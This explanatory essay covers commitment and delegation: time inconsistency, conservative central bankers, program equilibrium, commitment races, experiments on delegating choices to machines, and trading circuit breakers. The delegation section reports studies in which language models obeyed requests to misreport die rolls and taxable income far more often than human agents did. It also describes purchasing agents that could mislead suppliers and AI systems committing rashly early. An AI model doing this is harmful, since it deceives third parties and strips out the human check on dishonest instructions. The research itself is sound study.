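
### Why governments abandon good plans

A government may break its promises even if its preferences never change. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built. If people do build there, the government's best choice is to protect them with dams and levees. People foresee this and build. The government would have done better to rule out protection in advance, or to prohibit building there.

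Their main example is inflation. Suppose that unemployment is 5% when inflation is what people expected, and that each point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by one point. The government and the public both want 3% unemployment and no inflation, and measure their loss as

(unemployment − 3)² + inflation².

| Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
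| 0% | 0% | 5% | 4 |
| 0% | 1% | 4% | 2 |
| 2% | 2% | 5% | 8 |
| 2% | 0% | 7% | 16 |

If people expect no inflation, the government does best by creating 1%, so people who know this won't expect zero. The government has no reason to depart from what people expect only when they expect 2%, and unemployment is then back at 5%. A government that could bind itself to zero inflation would halve the loss it has at 2%.

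Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, calls the result surprising because it arises even when all households are identical. It also doesn't depend on policymakers being short-sighted. Kydland and Prescott's policymakers consider the whole future at every step, but by the time they choose, people have already formed their expectations and built their houses.

"Rules Rather than Discretion" (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) proposed that governments follow simple rules that make any departure obvious. Congress could, for instance, pass rules for monetary and fiscal policy that take effect only after two years. Updating slowly is then an advantage, because the government can't change its policy quickly enough to exploit people who relied on the old one.

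### Delegating to someone with different priorities

A fixed rule prevents the government from exploiting the public's expectations, but also from responding to a crisis. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed giving control of monetary policy to a central banker who cares more about inflation than the public does.

Suppose that after people have formed their expectations, a shock is equally likely to raise or lower unemployment by a given amount. The banker sees the shock and then chooses inflation. The table gives the public's average loss.

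| Who sets inflation | Average inflation | Loss with shocks of 1 point | Loss with shocks of 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banker with the public's priorities | 2% | 8.5 | 16.0 |
| Banker who gives inflation twice the weight | 1% | 5.6 | 13.9 |
| Banker who gives inflation five times the weight | 0.4% | 4.9 | 15.7 |
| Banker who never allows inflation | 0% | 5.0 | 20.0 |

The strictest central banker is the worst choice when shocks are large, because this banker does nothing when unemployment jumps, but if shocks are small, even the strictest is much better than one who shares the public's priorities. Rogoff proved that the ideal central banker gives inflation more weight than the public does, but not unlimited weight.

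*Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* proposes a different instruction that can do better still, which is to lower the inflation target and leave the banker's priorities alone. If the banker in the first row aimed for −2% instead of zero, average inflation would be zero and the losses would fall to 4.5 and 12. Lowering the target works fully only if changes in unemployment do not persist from one period to the next.

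A government that delegates to a banker might still overrule the banker. Rogoff argues in *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems* that a central bank's independence can help even if the legislature can later revoke it, as long as revoking it takes time. Legislators will complain about high interest rates this year but reappoint the banker, because doing so keeps next year's expected inflation low. Rogoff took seriously the objection that a government could overrule its central bank immediately, and thought that concern for its reputation might restrain the government in that case.

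The laboratory's outside board raises the same two issues. Its members should care more about safety than the laboratory's managers do, but a board that vetoed every change could block an urgent repair. And if the managers can dismiss the members the day after a veto, the board offers little protection.

### What makes a commitment effective

A commitment, like the slow seller's price, works only if others can see it. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) found that even a slight chance of misreading the leader's move removes the advantage of moving first.

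In *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, Turocy (2016) works through an example in which a leader can hold firm or give way, and a follower can yield or resist.

| Leader | Follower yields | Follower resists |
|---|---|---|
| Holds firm | Leader 5, follower 2 | Leader 3, follower 1 |
| Gives way | Leader 6, follower 3 | Leader 4, follower 4 |

If both sides choose at once, the leader gives way and earns 4, but a leader that visibly commits to holding firm earns 5. Suppose, however, that the follower misreads the leader's choice 1% of the time. A follower who is certain that the leader will hold firm will dismiss any sign to the contrary as a misreading and yield anyway. The leader could then earn 6 by giving way, so the follower has no reason to be certain.

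The result depends on both sides choosing without randomness. In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, van Damme and Hurkens (1997) showed that when the noise is small, there is always another equilibrium close to full commitment. In Turocy's example, the leader holds firm 99% of the time, and a follower who sees signs of giving way still yields about half the time. The leader earns 4.99 on average. Such an equilibrium exists as long as the follower reads the leader correctly at least three-quarters of the time. In an experiment with a similar game, reported in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, the behaviour of experienced players did not support Bagwell's prediction.

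*The Fragility of Commitment* shows that a small cost of checking what another party has committed to can remove the value of commitment among perfectly rational players, since nobody pays to check something they are already sure of. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, reply that real people are rarely so sure of what others will do, so they have a reason to check. A slow party need not worry much about occasional misreadings, but it should make its commitment easy to check.

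Secret instructions are weaker commitments than public ones. If the company privately tells its purchasing agent never to pay more than $1 a box, a supplier has no reason to believe the limit exists. In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) found that hidden contracts can't serve as commitments if everyone knows that two conditions hold: the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and some contract solves the usual problems of motivating the agent. Katz expected that these conditions would usually fail. When they do, contract terms written only to motivate the agent or share risk may also commit the agent in dealings with others. For example, suppliers who know that companies generally pay buyers a bonus for staying under budget may bargain less hard, even if they have never seen the contract.

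A commitment must also be hard to undo quietly. Schelling pointed out that the seller can offer the third person a small sum to cancel the buyer's bet on the house. The third person will collect nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so they may well agree. Bets with many people would be harder to cancel.

Finally, the commitment has to cover the cases that arise. Rogoff noted that lawmakers can't foresee every kind of economic shock, that vague exceptions invite abuse, and that detailed ones make it hard for the public to check whether the government is complying. Partial commitments can backfire. *The Limits of Commitment*, by Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, studies leaders who can commit to a range of actions but not to a single one. If the available ranges are separate intervals, the leader does at least as well as in the worst outcome when both sides choose at the same time, but with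 other kinds of ranges the leader may do worse.

### Programs that read each other's code

Computer programs can be unusually effective commitments because another program can read them before it acts. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers a single prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program to choose for them, and each program can read the text of both. If both players submit a program that cooperates when the other program is identical to it and cheats otherwise, both cooperate.

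The two programs match, so both cooperate, and in the packaging example each side earns 3. A player who submits any other program faces one that cheats, and earns at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing programs, so cooperation is an equilibrium even though the players will never meet again. The reaction lag is effectively zero because each program responds to the other's rule before either side has acted, so a slow organisation could take months to write its program and still not be exploited by a faster partner.

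Tennenholtz extended the result to games with any number of players. The programs can support any combination of strategies that gives each player at least as much as they could secure if all the others tried to minimize their payoff. Every program contains a punishment for each player, which it carries out if that player submits a different program.

Tennenholtz's equilibria work only if the programs match exactly. If two companies wrote programs that behave identically but differ by one space, both programs would cheat. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call these equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that run each other instead of comparing texts. Such programs respond the same way to any two opponents that act alike.

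*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise copies what the opponent's program would do against it. If two of these programs meet, each simulates the other, which simulates the first, and so on until one of them cooperates outright. All the others copy that choice. If the probability is 5%, the chain averages 20 steps. An opponent that always cheats earns 5 points 5% of the time and 1 point otherwise, an average of 1.2, which is still less than it would earn by cooperating.

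Both approaches require each side to know that the program it examines is the one that will act. A company could show its supplier one program and run another. Tennenholtz's players avoid this by submitting their programs to a shared computer, but competing firms may be unwilling to reveal their pricing software to such a system.

### The cost of losing flexibility

Strotz wondered why people don't bind themselves more often, and concluded that uncertainty was the main reason. People who don't know what they will want or be able to do next year will give something up to keep their options open.

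In the earlier example, suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the task will cost 14 instead of 6. The average cost is then 8, the same as the benefit, so a strict commitment is worth zero today. A fee of 3 for skipping the task works better. If the task costs 6, the person will do it, because doing it feels like a loss of 2, which is less than the fee. If it costs 14, they will pay the fee, because doing the task would feel like a loss of 10. The fee arrangement is therefore worth 0.375 today, while having no commitment is worth zero.

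In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) analysed this trade-off for consumers who expect both temptation to spend and real changes in their needs. Under certain conditions, the best arrangement is to require a minimum level of saving and let the consumer save more. The packaging company's board could similarly cap purchases from one supplier and leave everything below the cap to the manager. A manager with an urgent reason to exceed the cap could pay a surcharge from the department's budget, which is harder to abuse than an exception for "special circumstances".

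### Races to commit first

If commitment gives one side an advantage, both sides may try to commit first. Schelling imagined a buyer and seller who bargain by post and can each make a binding final offer. If the buyer signs a final offer of $16,000 while the seller's final offer of $19,000 is in the mail, there is no sale.

Suppose the seller would have accepted anything above $15,000. If neither side commits, they split the difference at $17,500 and gain $2,500 each. If only one commits, that side gains $4,000 and the other $1,000. If both commit, the sale fails and neither gains anything. Committing is worthwhile for each side as long as it thinks the other is less than 60% likely to commit. When each commits with exactly that probability, the sale fails 36% of the time and each side gains an average of $1,600, less than the $2,500 it would gain if neither could commit.

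*The Commitment Races Problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) raises the concern that AI systems may rush to bind themselves. A system that sees a rival's commitment may have to yield to it, so it has a reason to commit early, perhaps before it has thought through the consequences. Software can also make a commitment long before a human board could meet to discuss one. But a slow party may already be committed through its charter or a law. Schelling noted that being unable to receive messages can also be an advantage, because a rival's announcement can't deter a party that never receives it. If both parties are committed and neither can receive the other's announcement, they could easily lock themselves into conflict.

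The outcome is less severe if the parties can back down by accepting a penalty. In Dutta (2024), *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, players either make compatible demands and agree immediately, or make incompatible demands and agree later, after concessions that incur this penalty. A larger penalty makes a demand more credible, but also increases what players lose when their demands clash.

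Conditional commitments can avoid some clashes. The buyer could promise to pay no more than $16,000 unless the seller has made a similar promise, in which case both would accept $17,500. Tennenholtz's programs have this form, as do AI companies' if-then safety commitments, which specify precautions if a model reaches a given level of ability. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* extends the approach to private information, which players can agree to reveal only under set conditions. The main difficulty is that each side has to recognise the other's condition. A buyer's program and a seller's program could still deadlock if they use different definitions of a fair price.

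An expiry date limits the damage from a mistake. If both letters lapse after a week, the buyer and seller lose a week instead of the sale. But the other side may wait for the commitment to lapse. A seller who faces a lone commitment at $16,000 can gain $1,000 now or $2,500 after it lapses, and will wait if she values a dollar then at more than 40 cents now. Expiring commitments therefore work best against a party that can't wait long. The packaging company's yearly price limit may persuade a supplier that needs cash this month, while a supplier that plans five years ahead can hold out until the board meets in January.

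## Do people cooperate more when a machine acts on instructions given in advance?

Committing in advance can change how other people act, and it may also change what the person committing chooses. A supplier's manager who programs the shipping software in January doesn't yet feel the cash shortage that might tempt them to underfill boxes in March. Companies already delegate some dealings with suppliers to software. According to *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Pactum's AI agents negotiate with vendors for Walmart and close deals in days instead of weeks or months.

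In several experiments, people instructed machines to cooperate more than they did when acting for themselves. But people also use machines to cheat without explicitly telling them to, and some machines remove the need to cooperate.

### Programming a car in advance

In 2019, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch published experiments comparing people who drive a car with people who program one. The experiments had 1,225 volunteers in total, according to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019).

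In the first experiment, described in Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?*, 96 participants each played a prisoner's dilemma with three other people. For each of ten stops, they chose whether their simulated car would run the air conditioning for their own comfort or turn it off for the environment. They could not communicate. Half made the choice at each stop, and half programmed the car beforehand. Those who programmed it were significantly more likely to turn the air conditioning off. Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* reports that this effect did not depend on participants' social values, so it was not limited to people who already cared about others.

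De Melo and colleagues conclude that programming a machine makes selfish short-term rewards less salient, so people give more weight to wider goals. They found the same effect in tasks that didn't involve vehicles. Past experience also influenced how people programmed their cars, so a manager whose last supplier cheated may write less generous instructions.

An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018), reports four studies in which people made fairer decisions through an agent than in person. Some of these decisions were made in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing.

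A written policy might encourage the same restraint as a program, even without a machine to carry it out. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) reports that de Melo found the same increase in fairness when people stated in advance what they would do in every possible situation. But advance instructions do not always favour cooperation, since the paper also reviews negotiation and trading experiments in which people designed agents that were more selfish than people usually are in direct dealings.

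### A shared target

The collective-risk game models problems such as climate change, in which a group has to make sacrifices to avoid a later loss. In the version that Fernández Domingos and colleagues used, six players each start with 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared account. If the account reaches 120, the players keep the rest of their money. If it falls short, there is a 90% chance that they all lose that money too.

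A player who contributes 2 units every round keeps 20 if everyone else does the same. If nobody contributes, each player has a one-in-ten chance of keeping 40, which is worth 4 on average. A player who contributes nothing while the others each give 20 leaves the account at 100 and can also expect only 4, so free-riding is the better choice only if someone else makes up the difference.

Fernández Domingos and colleagues compared people playing for themselves with three arrangements involving agents. In the first, each participant chose one of five ready-made agents. Three of these always contributed a fixed amount, one contributed when the others had given enough, and one when they had not. In the second, participants programmed an agent by setting its first contribution, a threshold, and its response when the others' total was above, at or below that threshold. In the third, three people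 played in a group with three agents taken from successful groups of programmed agents.

| Players | Groups | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12 | 66.7% |
| Ready-made agents | 15 | 86.7% |
| Programmed agents | 8 | 87.5% |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 68.8% |

When people chose a ready-made agent, they picked the one that gave nothing less often, and the most generous one more often, than a model of human play had predicted. Among the programmed agents, 41% made up for low contributions by others, 31% always gave 2, and only 8% never gave anything.

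These samples are small. The agents' groups succeeded in 20 of 23 games and the people-only groups in 8 of 12, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. The pandemic prevented further sessions, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021). The people-only groups came from a previous experiment.

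Delegation had drawbacks even when groups succeeded. Earnings varied more among participants who used an agent than among those who played for themselves, and most agent users said they would rather play the next game themselves. More were willing to delegate again if they had programmed the agent than if they had picked one from a list.

### Generous delegates that miss the target

A larger experiment tested whether people stay cooperative once they can change their instructions. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) recruited 460 people in 115 groups of four for *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*. Each player had 40 coins, and if a group missed its target of 80, its players had a 50% risk of losing what they had left. Some participants played for themselves, and others programmed an agent that they could not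 adjust during the game. In both conditions, players in some groups could contribute 0, 2 or 4 coins a round, while those in other groups could contribute any whole number from 0 to 4.

Participants programmed an agent by setting its first contribution and its response to the others' average contribution in the previous round. They also chose a total at which it would switch to a second set of responses. After the game, they saw everyone's agent settings and earnings. The researchers then announced an unexpected second game with the same group, for which participants could reprogram their agents.

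With three options per round, groups that delegated contributed more in both games than groups that played for themselves. The delegating groups averaged 91.78 coins in the first game and 79.85 in the second. With five options, there was no significant difference. Participants who delegated also made nonzero contributions more often, whether they had three options or five.

Yet delegation did not make groups more successful. With five options, 91% of the groups that played for themselves reached the target in each game, compared with about half of those that delegated. With three options, the success rates did not differ significantly. People who played for themselves could see the total and adjust, and many gave a lot early and less later. Agents mostly kept giving similar amounts, so their groups' totals were scattered above and below the target.

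In this game, falling just short of the target costs players more than overshooting it. A group that reaches exactly 80 leaves each member with 20 coins, and one that overshoots to 92 leaves each with 17, but a group that stops at 79 leaves each with an average of about 10. If the totals of delegating groups are normally distributed around their aim with a standard deviation of 10 coins, a member earns an average of 14.5 coins when the group aims for 80 and 15.8 when it aims for 90. With a 90% risk of loss, the difference is larger, at 10.1 against 14.5. People who can't correct their agents during play should therefore aim above the target, and the second-game average of 79.85 was too low to be safe.

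A late check would also help. Four players can contribute at most 32 coins in the last two rounds, so people who reviewed the account after round eight could still bring any group with at least 48 coins to the target of 80. A slow principal would have to check only once. But a review would also give people another chance to hold back and let others pay.

Delegation changed how people responded to failure. Participants whose agents had failed raised their contributions in the second game much more than those whose agents had succeeded. Among groups that played for themselves, those that had failed contributed less in the second game than those that had succeeded. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that people who decide in advance are in a "cold" state of mind and react less to feeling betrayed.

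Only seven of the groups that played for themselves failed the first game, so there is little evidence about how they reacted. Giving up was also not costly, because at a 50% risk, members of a group in which nobody contributes earn an average of 20 coins each, the same as in a group that hits the target exactly. Persisting would be worth far more at the 90% risk used in the earlier experiment, because giving up there earns an average of only 4 coins each.

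### Mistakes before and during play

An agent follows its rule even if the rule was badly chosen. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2024), in *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma*, modelled whether this makes delegation worse than acting directly. In their model, people who play for themselves may contribute the wrong amount in any round. People who program an agent may get any of its settings wrong, and people who choose a ready-made agent may pick the wrong one. Over time, the simulated players copy strategies that earn more.

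With six players and a 90% risk, programmed agents succeeded more often than direct play when the chance of each error was below about 16%, and ready-made agents did so up to about 45%. This was mainly because even rare mistakes during play allowed the strategy of never contributing to spread quickly. When players could also choose whether to delegate, most did so at error rates of up to about 9% for programmed agents and 38% for ready-made ones.

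Comparing the two at the same error rate favours delegation, because people who delegate make fewer decisions and so have fewer chances to make a mistake. At an error rate of 10% per decision, someone who plays ten rounds has a 65% chance of at least one mistake. Someone who sets the four values of an agent's program has a 34% chance, and someone who picks an agent from a list has a 10% chance. People who play for themselves can also notice and repair their mistakes, which may be why they did so well in the experiment with five options. The model supports offering simple, tested agents more strongly than it supports delegation in general, but participants in the 2022 experiment preferred agents they could program.

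### Leaving the cheating to the machine

The instructions in these games were explicit, and a selfish agent could ruin its own principal's chances. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues removed both safeguards in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants saw ten rolls of a die and reported the results, earning one cent for each 1 they reported, two cents for each 2 and so on. They earned 35 cents in total if they reported honestly and 60 if they reported only sixes.

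Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others gave the job to a simple program by writing a rule for each number, choosing a set of example reports to train the program on, or setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". Two studies, with 597 and 801 participants, gave almost identical results.

| Method | Participants who chose honesty |
|---|---|
| Reporting the rolls themselves | 95% |
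| Writing rules | About 75% |
| Choosing training examples | About 50% |
| Setting a goal | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues argue that people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" can't avoid knowing what they have asked for, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine. The 15% figure is based on a strict standard that counted any setting short of full accuracy as cheating, but the main results also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported.

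Even with explicit rules, people were less honest than when they reported the die rolls themselves, which the researchers had not expected. Deciding in advance evidently doesn't make people more virtuous in every setting. Contributing in the collective-risk game could benefit a player if others also contributed, whereas cheating in the die game always benefited the cheater and hurt no other player.

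A company that uses a purchasing agent faces a similar choice of instructions. If a manager tells the agent to "cut packaging costs by 10%", it may pay suppliers late and make misleading claims to them, though the manager asked for neither. A manager who has to write "pay invoices 60 days late" is more likely to reconsider, and an auditor can find the instruction.

Köbis and colleagues also had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for human and machine agents. About a quarter of the instructions called for some cheating, and people did not request significantly more of it from machines than from humans. When told to cheat fully, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79% of the time, but many human agents reported honestly even though they lost money by disobeying.

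In another study, participants reported income subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, machines followed roughly 60% to 95% of requests for full cheating, and humans followed roughly 25% to 40%. A human delegate can therefore refuse a bad instruction, and a company loses that check when it replaces the delegate with a program that is more likely to comply.

Adding a general reminder about honesty to the models' instructions helped only a little in most cases. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls to the end of each user's request worked best, but someone has to foresee that form of cheating to write the ban. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the compliance rates may be out of date. Better models would not remove the effect of the dial, because it depends on people.

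### When drivers stop taking turns

A machine can also weaken cooperation by acting on a fixed rule at the last moment. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) had pairs of people drive small robotic cars towards each other along a single-lane road. They controlled the cars over the internet and earned up to $1.50 a round for reaching the far end quickly. A driver who left the road to let the other pass slowed down by 75%. The best solution over ten rounds was to take turns giving way.

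Some cars had automatic braking, which stopped the car once in front of an obstacle and left the next move to the driver. Others had automatic steering, which swerved if the driver kept going. The main experiment had 240 participants, and half the pairs could also send the messages "Go ahead." and "Thank you!"

| Assistance | Turn-taking without messages | Turn-taking with messages |
|---|---|---|
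| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Without messages, automatic braking raised the share of rounds in which one driver gave way to the other from 34.6% to 48.6%. Automatic steering reduced that share to 4.7%, but also reduced collisions.

The payoffs explain why. Suppose a clear run is worth 10 and giving way reduces that by 4. Two drivers who both keep going crash and get nothing, so each has a reason to give way sometimes, and taking turns earns them an average of 8. If an automatic swerve prevents the crash and reduces the payoff by only 3, two drivers who both keep going get 7 each. A driver who gives way gets 6 whatever the other does, so keeping going is always better. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, and both drivers get 7 instead of the 8 they would average by taking turns.

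When the cars had both systems, the automatic swerve cost more than giving way voluntarily. Drivers without messages then behaved much as they did with automatic braking alone, but messages no longer increased turn-taking. This higher cost therefore restored some of the incentive to give way, but not the habit of returning favours.

In a supplementary experiment with 60 people, Shirado and colleagues had some pairs drive with automatic steering for five rounds and without it for the next five. They found that the damage to reciprocity persisted in the later rounds. People may need time to build an understanding that they didn't have to form while the machine kept them apart.

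Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) followed up with *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, which compared physical and virtual cars, using 120 pairs, to test whether more realistic surroundings would help. Real surroundings encouraged communication and reciprocity, but automatic steering again made people more self-interested, and its effect was stronger than that of realism.

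De Melo's participants had to decide how their cars would treat other people, whereas Shirado's drivers made no such decision for the steering system, which protected them however selfishly they drove. To preserve cooperation, a designer could have the car slow the encounter down and leave the choice to the driver, or ask the driver in advance when the car should give way.

### What partners know about a delegate

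Instructing a machine to cooperate achieves less if others assume that the machine is uncooperative. In Fernández Domingos and colleagues' mixed groups, people knew that some members were agents but not which ones. In the groups that failed, 80% of the people believed that humans had contributed more, although the agents had given slightly more. In the successful groups, 48% still believed this, although the agents had given about 8% more.

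People can cooperate less just because they know their partner is a machine. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which people cooperated more with bots than with humans, until they learned that their partners were bots.

Unlike such a bot, a delegate has a principal who gains or loses by what it does. *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes an experiment in which people decided how much money to send to a machine. They were willing to share almost twice as much when they knew a person would receive the machine's earnings as when they had no information about who would receive them. A company should therefore make clear whom its agent represents.

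Using a language model as a delegate need not offend a partner either. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports an experiment in which people could let a language model make their decisions in economic games. Participants were about as generous to partners who had chosen to delegate as to partners whose decisions had been randomly assigned to the model. When people could delegate secretly, they did so about 41% of the time, and payoffs were no lower than in games that players knew were between humans.

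Showing a delegate's rule to partners lets it work as a commitment and may also prevent quarrels over bad results. Terrucha and colleagues found that most of the agents that gave little had conditional instructions and might have given more in another group. They suggest testing whether people who can see such instructions are more forgiving, since a low contribution then looks less like deliberate free-riding.

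## Does it help to slow fast systems down?

A machine can follow a bad instruction thousands of times before anyone notices. One remedy is to slow it down or pause it long enough for someone to react. Financial markets have the most experience with this because programs took over most trading there years before AI agents began making purchases. In one market crash, prices recovered just after a five-second pause in trading. In another case, a broker lost $460 million because nothing stopped its faulty program for 45 minutes.

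### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5% to 6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed this "Flash Crash" in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. News about European debt had already unsettled traders, and by 2:30 p.m. the standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

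| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company's program starts to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who have built up about 3,300 contracts, sell 2,000 of them, and the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade 27,000 contracts but add only 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7% |
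| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| 2:51 | The fund's program stops selling while prices are rising fast |
| 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The fund's program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders then doubled the volume by passing the same contracts back and forth, the program would try to sell 1,800, although no new buyer had arrived. It finished the whole sale in 20 minutes. The fund had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts by combining manual orders with programs that considered price and time.

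The high-frequency traders behaved as usual during the crash, which was caused by the combined effect of programs that were each following their usual rule. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, compared the 16 most active short-term trading accounts on the day of the crash and the three days before. The relationship between these accounts' buying and the price did not change when the price fell. Together, the accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, so they could not absorb a sale of 75,000.

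The exchange's safeguard stopped trading for five seconds when the next trades would have moved the price by more than six index points, or about 0.6%. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The exchange then matched the waiting orders in an auction at a single price. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause gave traders a chance to supply the missing offers to buy.

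A five-second pause is too short for a person to work out why a market is crashing, but long enough for a program to place an order. The timing suggests that the pause helped, since the price had been falling faster than ever just before it. But a single case can't prove this. The E-mini had lost more than 5% in under five minutes, and the low price might have brought buyers back anyway.

Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini recovered. Trading firms had programmed their systems to stop after large price moves, and staff then had to check whether the data were wrong and how much the firm could lose. Some firms switched to manual trading but could follow only a few shares. These separate pauses removed many of the traders who normally stand ready to buy, while sell orders kept arriving. Some of those orders met only placeholder bids of a penny. The exchanges later cancelled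 more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The futures exchange's pause, by contrast, had stopped buyers and sellers together.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

A pause could have saved Knight Capital, a large US broker, most of the money it lost on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had copied new trading software to only seven of the company's eight servers. The eighth still had an old program that no longer registered when it had filled an order, so it kept buying and selling. It made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions and lost over $460 million on them, an average of roughly $170,000 for each second the program ran.

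People had several chances to stop it. Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not usually read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit did not stop the trading. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so engineers looked for the cause while it was still running. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old program on those servers too.

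At that morning's average pace, Knight's unwanted positions would have passed the $2 million limit in about a second. An automatic stop at that limit would have acted roughly 2,700 times faster than the staff did. It would have worked without anyone diagnosing the fault, which is what took the engineers so long.

### Circuit breakers and price bands

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically halts or slows activity when a measurement crosses a set limit. After the Flash Crash, the SEC introduced one for individual shares. If a share's price moved by 10% within five minutes, all US markets stopped trading it for five minutes. During the halt, traders could look for news, check their data and revise their orders.

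A price band blocks trades outside a set range but lets trading continue inside it. With a 5% band around a recent price of $100, an order to sell at any price could not be filled below $95, so the penny trades of the Flash Crash would have been impossible. The band prevents a bad trade, whereas a halt begins only after the price has moved.

Bands work less well when a share's value has really changed. If bad news makes the $100 share worth $80, nobody will want to buy it at $95, and trading will stall until the band moves. The CFTC and SEC staffs therefore thought that bands and pauses might work well together, because bands would prevent freak trades and pauses would let traders find a new price.

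### Racing for an outdated price

Speed can also be wasteful in normal trading. In 2015, the economists Budish, Cramton and Shim argued that modern exchanges reward traders for being slightly faster than others, even when their speed benefits nobody else. This happens because exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive.

Suppose a dealer offers to sell 1,000 shares at $10.00, and public news then raises the value of each share to $10.05. Two traders, Ana and Ben, run programs that try to buy the shares before the dealer can cancel the offer. Ana's order reaches the exchange after 100 microseconds (millionths of a second), the dealer's cancellation after 103 and Ben's order after 105. Ana gains $50 at the dealer's expense, and her order removes the outdated price 3 microseconds sooner than the cancellation would have.

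If there are 1,000 such races a year, the total prize is $50,000 a year. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally fast at first, so each wins half the races, and a faster connection costs $20,000 a year.

| | Ana's yearly gain | Ben's yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither buys the connection | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Only Ana buys it | $30,000 | $0 |
| Both buy it | $5,000 | $5,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both buy the connection and together waste $40,000. The dealer still loses $50,000 a year and has to recover it from other customers. If they trade 10 million shares with the dealer, they pay half a cent more per share.

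Budish and colleagues proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, without showing them to other traders. It then works out the single price at which the most shares can change hands, and everyone who trades pays or receives that price. Orders that arrive early in the interval get no priority over later ones.

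In the example, the dealer would usually have time to cancel. If the dealer didn't, Ana and Ben would have to bid against each other, which would push the price close to $10.05 and give the dealer most of the gain. Ana's 5-microsecond lead over Ben would matter only if an auction's deadline fell within that gap, which would happen about once in 20,000 races, so a faster connection would no longer be worth $20,000.

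### How much the races cost

Ordinary market data record who won a race but not who lost it, because an order that arrives too late does not appear in the list of trades and offers. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, therefore obtained the London Stock Exchange's full record of messages, which includes failed attempts to trade or cancel. Their sample had 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

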